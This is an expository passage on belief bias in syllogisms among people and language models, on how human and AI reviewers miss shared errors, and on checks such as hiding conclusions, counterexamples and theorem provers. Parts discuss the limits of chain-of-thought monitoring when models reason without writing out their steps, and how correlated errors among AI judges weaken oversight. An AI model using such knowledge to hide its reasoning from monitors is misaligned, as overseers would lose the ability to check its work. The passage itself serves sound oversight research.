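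How suspicious a missing step is depends on the model. A strong model might judge a two-premise syllogism correctly in a single pass, so a missing step doesn't prove that it guessed. In Duzan and Stickland's tests, most models needed written reasoning once they had to connect six facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't need it until there were 15. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent models' growing ability to reason without writing out their steps casts doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. Its experiments suggest that developers can train models to write more informative chains of thought, though it isn't clear how well the gains would survive further training.

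Longer arguments only partly solve the problem. In the task of choosing between two everyday options, the researchers rewrote the incidental details they could so that a model had to connect several facts to discover why they mattered. Detection for those details rose from 12% to 51%, so the monitor still missed about half the cases. In the coding task, where detection was already high, it changed only from 84% to 82%.

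But those extra steps were part of the influence, because the model couldn't react to an airline's treatment of workers until it had worked out that a company several contracts away had withheld overtime pay. A longer syllogism would require more written logic, but the model would still recognise a familiar conclusion at once. The rise to 51% therefore doesn't suggest that belief bias will become more visible in longer arguments. An exception might be a conclusion whose truth the model has to work out, such as a claim about the product of two large numbers.

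### The missing experiment

No study seems to have measured how often a reviewer can detect belief bias from a model's reasoning traces on syllogisms. Researchers have measured how belief changes models' verdicts on syllogisms and how well traces reveal other influences. The example about cows and birds comes closest to connecting the two, but it is a single trace. The rates in this section, from 5% to 94%, can't substitute for such a study because they vary so much between tasks and none of the influences was a conclusion's believability.

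The experiment would not be difficult to design. A model would judge sets of arguments with the same form but believable, unbelievable or nonsense content, several times each. The researchers would pick out the arguments on which its verdict reliably changed with the content, and mix the traces from these with traces from arguments on which content made no difference. Reviewers would read one trace at a time and say whether any step failed to follow and whether they thought believability had influenced the verdict. A second group would do the same after seeing only the argument and the verdict, and comparing the two groups would show how much the traces added.

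The model would need to make enough belief-driven errors to study. The best models make too few on standard syllogisms, but Qwen3-32B would be a reasonable candidate, since it still rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions after reasoning. A model that wrongly rejects a valid argument may invent a flaw in it, so these errors would also test whether reviewers can recognise that the argument is valid. The argument about cars does not test this.

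## Which errors human reviewers are likely to miss

Until someone runs that experiment, we have to predict which errors human reviewers will miss. We can base the prediction on the mistakes people make themselves and on how well they judge AI answers on other subjects.

### Shared and unshared errors

The table sorts errors on syllogisms and selection tasks by who makes them. The last column is a prediction based mainly on people's own accuracy, since the studies of these errors did not have people review a model's answers.

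| Who makes it | Error | Would a human reviewer help? |
|---|---|---|
| People and models | Accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion | Rarely, if the reviewer believes the conclusion too |
| People and models | Rejecting a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | Sometimes, if the reviewer works through the premises |
| People and models | Drawing the wrong conclusion from hard forms, such as "no artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists" | Rarely, since people found the right conclusion only 3% of the time |
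| People and models | Choosing the cards a rule names | Rarely for arbitrary rules, more often for rules like the drinking age |
| Mainly models | Drawing a conclusion when nothing follows | Sometimes, since people are also reluctant to say that nothing follows |
| Mainly models | Choosing cards that make the "if" part of a rule false | Partly, since the choice looks odd to people but they may not know the right one |
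| Mainly models | Following a formal rule to an absurd conclusion | Usually |
| Mainly people | Belief bias on standard syllogisms that the best models judge almost perfectly | No, and the reviewer may overrule a correct verdict |
| Mainly people | Judging a fallacy differently when told that a person or an AI wrote it | No |

The last row comes from *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which gave people and models the same arguments with different source labels. The labels swayed people's judgments of fallacies more than models'.

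Whether people and models share an error depends on the model. Small models, and larger ones that answer without reasoning, often accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The best reasoning models seldom do. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 fall in between. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, both got over 99% of items right when logic and belief agreed and about 92% when they conflicted, although that test's nonsense items make the comparison imperfect. People and models can also share a difficulty to different degrees, as Wang and Shi found for the effect of logical form on accuracy.

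A reviewer may notice an error that people seldom make but still replace it with another wrong answer. With the rule about plural words and positive emotions, for example, most people would see that a model was wrong to choose "dog", but many would then choose "crises" and "happiness", which is also wrong.

### How shared errors add up

Suppose an organisation relies on an argument only if a model and a human reviewer both judge it valid. The table shows how often each accepts invalid arguments. The model's rates come from Bertolazzi and colleagues, and the human rates are the averages from Evans and colleagues. The bottom row is the product of the two rates for each kind of conclusion, which is how often both would accept an invalid argument if they err independently within each kind.

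| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, without written reasoning | 32.5% | 2.0% | 17.2% |
| People | 71% | 10% | 40.5% |
| Both accept the argument | 23.1% | 0.2% | 11.6% |

Someone who knew only the two averages would multiply 17.2% by 40.5% and expect 7.0% of invalid arguments to pass both checks. In fact 11.6% would pass, because the model and the reviewer are both weakest on arguments with believable conclusions. When the two kinds of conclusion are equally common, the share that passes is

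(model's average × people's average) + ¼ × (model's gap × people's gap),

where each gap is the difference between the believable and unbelievable rates. Here that gives 0.070 + ¼ × 0.305 × 0.61 = 0.116.

The second term disappears if either gap is zero. A reviewer who wrongly accepted 40.5% of both kinds of argument would be as accurate on average as the people in the table, but would let only 7.0% through. The people in this example reject 59.5% of all invalid arguments, but only about a third of the ones the model has accepted.

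A better model makes fewer errors, but they still overlap with the errors people make. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning, it accepted 13.4% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the kind people are worst at catching, and none of those with unbelievable ones. Just under 5% of invalid arguments would then pass both the model's check and a human reviewer's, compared with just under 3% predicted from their average error rates.

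These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the people and the model judged different items. The people read short articles built on a few forms of syllogism, while the model read bare syllogisms of many forms. The real overlap could be larger, since Lampinen and colleagues found that people and models tended to fail on the same syllogisms even within one condition. Believable conclusions are also probably more common outside balanced tests, and if 80% of invalid arguments had believable conclusions, 18.5% would pass both checks.

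### How people judge AI answers and explanations

The people in that example judged the arguments on their own, but a reviewer usually sees the model's answer and some explanation for it. The explanation could expose a mistake or make it more convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked facts with a language model or a search engine, and those using the model relied on it too much when its explanation was wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read a model's standard explanations were generally too confident that its answers were right. The model's own confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than theirs.

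A more recent experiment compared several kinds of explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. These are the percentages of answers they accepted:

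| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this. The full chain of thought also helped, because it raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People's overall accuracy was 60.4% with either explanation. They accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

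Each group had 25 people, so each percentage comes from about 100 answers, and differences of up to roughly 14 points could be chance. The clearest result is that people accepted around half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

Participants' judgments were also less accurate when they said that a chain of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they said it hadn't helped, they judged 36% of the answers to be correct, and 67% of their judgments were right.

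### Missing steps are harder to see than contradictions

People reviewing reasoning catch some types of mistake more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, along with the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited others to omit an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Each participant saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

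| Explanation | Said it contained an error (%) |
|---|---|
| No error introduced | 15.5 |
| Missing step | 39.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 |

The false alarms in the first row matter because some people who reported an error in a faulty explanation would have reported one even if the explanation had been sound. The discrimination measure d′, which allows for this, is about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions.

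Of these errors, a missing step is the most like an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. In the argument about cows and birds, the model relied on the fact that birds are not mammals without stating it, and a reader who knows this may fill it in too. Park and colleagues suggest that people may think an omitted step is too obvious to mention, and so never ask whether it is justified. Some omissions are harmless, so the 39% is hard to interpret purely as failure. The six models they tested were also worst at spotting missing steps.

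People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read an error-free explanation. Those who agreed more with the model's verdict also reported fewer errors, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.29). Agreement may have made people less careful, but participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error may instead have made them disagree with the verdict.

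People also reported errors less often when the explanation was worded more confidently. They reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with cautious wording such as "might", 47.0% of those with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording such as "definitely". The paper describes these figures as averages over the three types of error, but they are too low unless they also include the error-free explanations. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, whether or not it also made real errors harder to find.

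People can do much better when the error is easy to locate. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people recruited in university classes to look for errors in GPT-5's reasoning, presented in six formats. With a plain chain of thought, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged errors in 7.7% of correct traces. They did worse on both measures with the most popular format, which sets out a plan before carrying it out, at 57.1% and 19.2%.

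The comparison between formats is rough because each participant looked for errors in only one trace per format, and the mix of problems with errors differed between formats. More importantly, the researchers introduced only wrong calculations and premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. A reviewer can find these by checking the trace against the problem. An invalid argument with a believable conclusion may contain no false or contradictory statement, so the 95.5% is weak evidence about whether people would catch one.

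Bad logic can still make an AI's explanation less convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an AI gave misleading explanations of whether news headlines were true. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). The effect for true headlines was almost as large but not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that logic matters only for false headlines.

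Reviewers' opinions of AI can also affect their judgment. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess an AI-written text and a human-written one on the same topic. Participants' prior views of AI's logical ability significantly influenced how logical they found the AI's text. A reviewer who thinks highly of a model may therefore overlook missing steps in its argument.

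### Reviewers who disagree with the conclusion

There is good evidence that people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), 237 people solved five syllogisms and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else. For one problem, the argument was the participant's own, and the researchers falsely told them that they had originally given a different answer.

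Just under half of the participants didn't notice the switch, and 56% of those rejected their own argument. They rejected it 66% of the time when their original answer was wrong and 41% of the time when it was right, so they were more discriminating as well as more critical. In a second experiment with 174 people, the corresponding rejection rates were 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

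The second experiment also measured how critical people were of their own arguments while writing them. Participants first gave a quick answer and then had to justify it, with the option of changing it. Most kept their answer, and they changed wrong answers (17%) about as rarely as right ones (13%). So they could find many of the flaws, but mostly did so when they thought the argument was someone else's.

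This suggests that people might catch mistakes in a model's reasoning that they would miss in their own. However, the switch meant that participants always started out disagreeing with the argument they were judging, because they believed they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues expect people to be as uncritical of someone else's argument as of their own if they agree with its conclusion, and cite the 1983 experiments in support. Their result is therefore encouraging mainly for cases where the reviewer starts out disagreeing with the model.

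Studies of political arguments suggest that reviewers with different beliefs will miss different errors. *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies in which liberals and conservatives judged syllogisms with political conclusions. Both groups had trouble seeing the flaws in arguments for their own side and the validity of arguments for the other side. People's agreement with the conclusions entirely explained this bias, according to *When Political Ideology Undermines Logical Reasoning*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) extends the research to beliefs about the environment.

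Two reviewers with opposite beliefs should therefore make different mistakes. The 1983 averages give an idea of how much this could help. The table shows how often both reviewers would accept an argument if they judged it independently.

| | Both accept a valid argument | Both accept an invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Both believe the conclusion | 79% | 50% |
| One believes it and one doesn't | 50% | 7% |
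| Neither believes it | 31% | 1% |

If both reviewers believe the conclusion, their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is valid, because they would also both accept half of the invalid arguments. If they have opposite beliefs about the conclusion, they are seven times as likely to both accept a valid argument as an invalid one. However, they also disagree on about 45% of valid arguments and 67% of invalid ones. A disagreement is a reason for an organisation to check the argument again, but it doesn't show which reviewer is right.

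It's also much easier to find people who disagree about politics than people who disagree about ordinary facts. Nobody doubts that cars have engines, so adding reviewers with different politics won't help with the argument about oil.

### Time, training and expertise

People need time to resolve a conflict between logic and belief. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants took longer over problems with this conflict and still got more of them wrong. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* likewise interprets the time people spend looking at such problems as a sign that resolving the conflict takes extra work. A reviewer in a hurry will probably do worse, since time pressure increases belief bias. But extra time doesn't eliminate the bias, since participants in the 1983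 experiments showed it even though they could take as long as they liked.

What people do with the time matters too. Evans and colleagues recorded whether participants mentioned both premises when they talked through or explained their answers, and combined the results of all three experiments:

| | Accepted it after mentioning both premises | Accepted it without mentioning both |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, unbelievable | 79% | 31% |
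| Invalid, believable | 70% | 77% |

Participants who mentioned both premises were far more likely to accept a valid argument they disbelieved, but only slightly less likely to accept an invalid one they believed. Some may have mentioned the premises only to justify a decision they had already made, so these results don't prove that rereading the premises would have changed anyone's mind. Still, they suggest that "check the premises" is better advice for avoiding rejecting valid arguments than for catching believable fallacies. To catch those fallacies, a reviewer has to look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

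Some kinds of training and prompting help people spot flawed reasoning. *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (2022) reviews research in which people recognised fallacies better if they were familiar with them, took part in a dialogue or were told to consider the opposite point of view. In an MIT Media Lab study, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. They were better at spotting flawed ones when an AI asked them questions about the reasoning than when it explained its own verdict or gave no feedback. A question makes people do some of the checking themselves, whereas they can accept an explanation without checking it.

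General reasoning ability also helps. But in the data that Trippas and colleagues reanalysed, better reasoners had their largest advantage when conclusions were unbelievable. Choosing reviewers for this ability would probably raise overall accuracy, but it would help least with fallacies that have believable conclusions, which reviewers are already inclined to accept.

Subject knowledge can make an explanation unnecessary. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately had to give it before seeing the AI's. When they saw only the AI's answer, 80% of their judgments were right, compared with 47% for people who were unsure or couldn't solve the problem. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy ranged from 62% to 79%, depending on the type of explanation. Few participants were this confident, so the differences between explanations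 may be due to chance, but those who could solve the problem clearly had an advantage.

Knowing a subject is different from knowing whether an argument about it is valid. A mechanic can easily think of something that needs oil but has no engine, which is enough to refute the argument about cars. But because the mechanic is certain that cars have engines, he or she may never look for a counterexample. None of these experiments compared experts and novices on arguments where logic and belief conflict in the expert's own field.

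### Rejecting a sound argument because it is surprising

A reviewer may reject a sound argument (a valid one with true premises) because its conclusion is hard to believe, even though the conclusion must be true. In the 1983 experiments, people rejected 44% of the valid arguments that had unbelievable conclusions. Evans and colleagues compare belief bias with the finding of Lord, Lepper and Ross (1979) that people accept research at face value when they agree with its results, but criticise its design when they don't.

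This matters more as models improve. Suppose that a reviewer has to approve every argument that Qwen3-14B accepts after reasoning step by step, and errs as often as the people in 1983. The results below use the main accuracy figures from Bertolazzi and colleagues:

| | Model alone | Model and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid arguments accepted | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Valid arguments with believable conclusions accepted | 95% | 85% |
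| Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions accepted | 93% | 52% |

The reviewer has almost no fallacies to catch, but rejects over 40% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions that the model correctly accepted. As before, the model and the people judged different items, and a trained reviewer should do better than these students. Still, the example shows that a reviewer who improves a weak model's decisions can make a strong model's decisions worse.

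Reviewers are often right to be suspicious of surprising conclusions, but a surprising conclusion is a weaker sign of a bad argument when fewer of the model's arguments are invalid. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of the invalid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and 44% of the valid ones. If half of these arguments are invalid, about two thirds of the rejections will be correct. If only 5% are invalid, the same reviewer will be correct in about one rejection in ten. Reviewers who learned to distrust surprising results from earlier models may not adjust quickly enough.

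The laboratory tests also understate the harm of rejecting arguments because their conclusions are hard to believe. The unbelievable conclusions in these tests are usually false, like the claim that some cigarettes are not addictive, so rejecting them does no harm outside the test. When a model makes a real discovery, the surprising conclusion is true. It may be the most valuable thing the model has found, or it might be a warning, such as evidence that a trusted safety test doesn't work. Approving an argument for something everyone already believed changes much less.

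When a reviewer rejects a sound argument, the mistake can be hard to discover because people may never use the result or test it again. If the reviewer had instead approved a bad argument, someone relying on the result might eventually notice that it was wrong. The reviewer's record will also show the mistaken rejection as a caught error, and training a model on such verdicts would reward it for conclusions that people already find believable.

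## Checks that do not depend on a believable conclusion

A reviewer who shares a model's beliefs will tend to miss the errors that come from them, even when reading carefully. Some checks get round this by removing the content, and others leave the verdict to a program that has no beliefs. An item from the training data of SemEval-2026 Task 11 is useful for comparing them. In plainer wording, it is:

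- Not all canines are fish.
- No fish are mammals.
- Therefore all canines are mammals.

Every line is true, but the argument is invalid. We learn only that some canines aren't fish, which doesn't prove that they are mammals.

### Replacing the terms

The easiest check is to replace the meaningful words with made-up ones and ask again: "Not all drins are wocks. No wocks are tups. Therefore all drins are tups." If a model called the original valid and calls this version invalid, its first answer probably depended on the content. If it calls both valid, the check doesn't reveal the error, and the model either can't judge the form or tends to answer "valid" whatever the argument.

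Human reviewers may do better with familiar words. Replacing "canines" with "birds" gives the argument that not all birds are fish, no fish are mammals, and therefore all birds are mammals. The premises are still true, but the conclusion is now false. The argument about canines has the same form, so it is invalid too. One such substitution is enough to show that an argument is invalid, but failing to think of one doesn't show that the argument is valid.

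The best evidence for this check comes from *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite arguments in standard sentences with letters for the terms, such as "All B are A". Accuracy rose from 92.1% on the original text to 98.95%, and the content effect on the contest's measure fell from 10.6 to 2.1. With about 48 arguments in each cell, an unbiased system would show a content effect of roughly 4.4 by chance at 92.1% accuracy and 1.7 at 98.95%. The rewriting therefore removed nearly all of the effect beyond what chance would produce.

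The rewriting also simplified the sentences, so this test didn't isolate the effect of removing content. Accuracy was 96.85% with full logical symbols, but a third notation, which listed predicates and their arguments, lowered it to 77.5%, well below the result for ordinary text.

Replacement can also be part of training. Li and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on arguments in which abstract placeholders replaced real things.

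The check can miss a flaw in ordinary prose when a word changes meaning partway through an argument. If a report uses "safe" to mean "passed its tests" in one sentence and "harmless" in the next, replacing both uses with "wock" gives the argument a valid form and hides the flaw.

### Hiding the conclusion

Another check that takes little effort is to show a reviewer only the premises and ask what follows about canines and mammals. The right answer is "nothing". A reviewer who gives that answer and then sees the model's conclusion will know that something is wrong. The method should also help with valid arguments for surprising conclusions, since a conclusion is harder to dismiss when the reviewer has derived it.

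The evidence for hiding the conclusion is indirect, and not all of it is encouraging. Belief can still suggest an answer if the question contains words such as "canines" and "mammals". In 2024, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested models that had to choose a conclusion instead of judging one. Belief still affected some of the models, and the models often failed to recognise when nothing followed. It therefore makes sense to replace the terms as well as hide the conclusion, and to offer "nothing follows" as an explicit choice.

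A variation is to ask a reviewer separately whether the premises prove the conclusion and whether they prove its denial. The premises are consistent, so they can't prove both that all canines are mammals and that some are not. If the reviewer accepts both arguments, we know without an answer key that they have made at least one mistake.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this idea to pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't detect what the paper calls a flip, in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' general tendency to answer "yes", contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the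 dataset.

A reviewer with belief bias will often give opposite answers about a conclusion and its negation, and so appear consistent. For example, the reviewer may accept "therefore all canines are mammals" and reject "therefore some canines are not mammals" because only the first is believable. Asking about both is therefore a good way to find reviewers who say "valid" too readily, but a poor way to find those who follow belief.

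### Asking for a counterexample

A more demanding request is for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A world with one canine, one fish and one mammal, and no overlap between the three classes, is enough here. The premises are true because not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is false because the only canine isn't a mammal.

If a model produces a correct counterexample, the argument is invalid, and a simple program can confirm that the counterexample is correct. If the model fails to produce one, we learn much less, because Rabern and colleagues found that many models that judge arguments well are poor at building counterexamples. Asking for a counterexample is therefore most useful with a reasoning model that can build them, and a reviewer should check that each one makes all the premises true.

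For syllogisms, a program can do the whole search. Anything in the world either is or isn't a canine, a fish and a mammal, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of thing. Whether the premises and conclusion are true depends only on which of these kinds exist, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible worlds to check. Both premises about canines hold in 48 of them, and the conclusion is false in 40 of those 48. If the argument were valid, the conclusion would be false in none of them. Arguments about relations, such as who supervises whom, have no such limit in general, and no program can settle every one of them.

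The clearest cases of surprising conclusions that people can check without finding them believable come from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial formulas that move every point of a space to a point in the same space. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant calculated from the formulas is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can always undo the movement. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. People can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that two different points end up in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

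Other disproofs take more work to check. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof ("OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", The Decoder, May 2026). In both cases, a reviewer who relied on mathematicians' long-held expectations would have had a reason to reject a correct result.

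### Translating into logic and running a prover

The most expensive of these checks separates reading an argument from judging it. A language model translates the sentences into logical notation, and a program called a theorem prover works out whether the conclusion follows. The argument about canines becomes:

- ∃x (canine(x) ∧ ¬fish(x)): something is a canine and not a fish.
- ∀x (fish(x) → ¬mammal(x)): anything that is a fish is not a mammal.
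- Conclusion: ∀x (canine(x) → mammal(x)): anything that is a canine is a mammal.

The program adds the denial of the conclusion, "some canine is not a mammal", to the premises and checks for a contradiction. A valid argument would produce one, but this argument doesn't, so it is invalid.

A program can also check a syllogism by looking up its form in a list of valid ones, a shortcut that Muhamad and colleagues used, as did Fu, He and colleagues (2026) in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Logicians label the sentence types A ("all"), E ("no"), I ("some") and O ("some are not"), and number the four arrangements of the terms, so each form has a code of three letters and a number. The argument about canines is EOA-1, which isn't among the 24 valid codes out of 256, so the program would reject it.

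Four entries in the contest used a prover, a solver or a list in this way:

| System | What reaches the verdict | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9, a theorem prover | 95.3 | 3.2 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | A vote of five models, with the solver Z3 settling 3–2 splits | 94.3 | 2.9 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Fixed rules and a list of valid forms | 100 | 0 |
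| Fu and colleagues | A list of the 24 valid forms | 100 | 0 |

The second row comes from cross-validation on the contest's 960 training items, and the others from its smaller test set.

Kartáč and colleagues provide the best evidence that the prover itself makes a difference. Their translator was Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model. On 500 training items, the full system scored 95.8% with a content effect of 2.3. When Qwen judged the original English by itself, it scored 84.2% with a content effect of 14.7. When it judged its own formulas in place of Prover9, it did even worse, scoring 79.2% with a content effect of 20.2. The formulas still used meaningful names for the classes, so the notation didn't hide the content. (The contest's measure also picks up a leaning towards one answer, so belief needn't account for all of this.)

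A larger translator wasn't more accurate. For the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, accuracy was 91.4% with the reasoning model and only 77.8% with the ordinary one. The format mattered more than the size. When the researchers asked the small model to write directly in Prover9's notation instead of the more familiar LaTeX, 18% of its formulas contained syntax errors and accuracy fell to 86%.

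Akinfaderin and Diallo used a solver more sparingly, because their translations often made valid arguments look invalid. They used its result only when the five models split 3–2, which happened on 76 of the 960 arguments. The result differed from the majority answer in 30 of these cases and was correct in 19 of those 30. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 94.5% on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but fell from 96.0% to 93.8% on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

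They propose that close votes are a sign of belief bias, which the solver then corrects. Their accuracies only weakly support this. The vote's content effect, by the balanced formula, was only 0.8 points before the solver was applied and 0.4 afterwards. The design also can't help when all five models make the same mistake, because those arguments never reach the solver.

### How belief gets back in

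A prover's verdict is reliable only if the translation it receives is accurate. Akinfaderin and Diallo give an example that begins, "There are no humans that are not made of glass." This means that all humans are made of glass. The model translated it as "no humans are made of glass", and the solver rejected a valid argument. The double negative may have caused the error, but the content may have too, since the mistranslation is true and the original premise is false.

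All 11 of the solver's wrong interventions rejected valid arguments, eight of which had unbelievable content. That is suggestive, but if both kinds of content were equally likely among these errors, eight or more would be unbelievable about 11% of the time. When the solver judged every argument, it wrongly rejected slightly more of the valid arguments with believable conclusions than of those with unbelievable ones. The results therefore don't establish that belief affected the translations in general.

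The risk is greater in ordinary prose. A syllogism has two premises, three terms and four types of sentence, so a translator has few decisions to make. In a paragraph of a report, the translator has to decide which sentences are premises, whether two phrases mean the same thing, and which unstated assumptions the writer intended. Belief can affect the outcome at each of these decisions. In the earlier argument about cows and birds, for instance, a translator might add the premise that no birds are mammals, and the prover would then correctly certify an argument that the writer never made.

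On the contest's harder tasks, Muhamad and colleagues applied their method to arguments in 12 languages with irrelevant sentences added, and its accuracy on validity fell from 100% to 90.6%. A simpler version without the partial translation into English sometimes combined irrelevant sentences into a valid form when the original argument was invalid. This mistake is more dangerous than the usual translation error because it makes a bad argument look proven.

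One precaution is to trace every formal premise back to a sentence in the original. Kartáč and colleagues used a method that makes this easier. Once the prover has found an argument valid, their program removes one premise at a time and reruns the prover to find which premises the proof needs, so a reviewer can concentrate on those. In their tests with irrelevant sentences, this method scored 88 out of 100 at identifying the relevant premises, while asking the language model to pick them scored 73.

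It also helps if the person comparing the formulas with the text works sentence by sentence and hasn't seen the conclusion. Even with a perfect translation, the formal check tests only validity, so someone still has to find out whether the premises are true.

### How alike two models' mistakes are

Many organisations use a second language model as the reviewer, because it is quick and can read ordinary prose. This works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the first model. We can't judge this from the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

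A better measure asks how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If those two models agree on 94% of the questions, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to questions with several options. Two models that are both wrong but choose different answers shouldn't count as agreeing. For each question, the extended measure multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. It then averages these sums over all questions. To estimate chance agreement, it assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

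They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This is a correlation, since the researchers could not change a model's similarity without changing its ability.

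Across 130 models, mistakes also became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, the figure was 87%. This measure is useless when the only answers are "valid" and "invalid", because two wrong answers are always the same. The relevant measure there is how often both models err on the same argument.

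### More reviewers, or different ones

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another, a task close to judging validity. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

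independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many similar judges one added, the number could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, so written reasoning didn't make their errors more independent.

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even on the items where people largely agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Using people's answers as the standard also makes belief bias harder to detect, because a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

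If a group of models has to take its answer from one of its members, it can be right only on questions that at least one member gets right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On open-ended mathematics, the models all failed on 5.2% of questions, although a calculation that allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%. In the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

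Choosing a reviewer from another company seems an obvious remedy, but it isn't a dependable one. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's test was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues explain why a different model family may achieve little. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

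p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose both have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will both accept the same 9.8% of false claims: 4% that they would share if their errors were independent, plus 5.8% from the correlation. Switching to a reviewer with a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a reviewer with an error rate of 10% lowers it to 6.3%.

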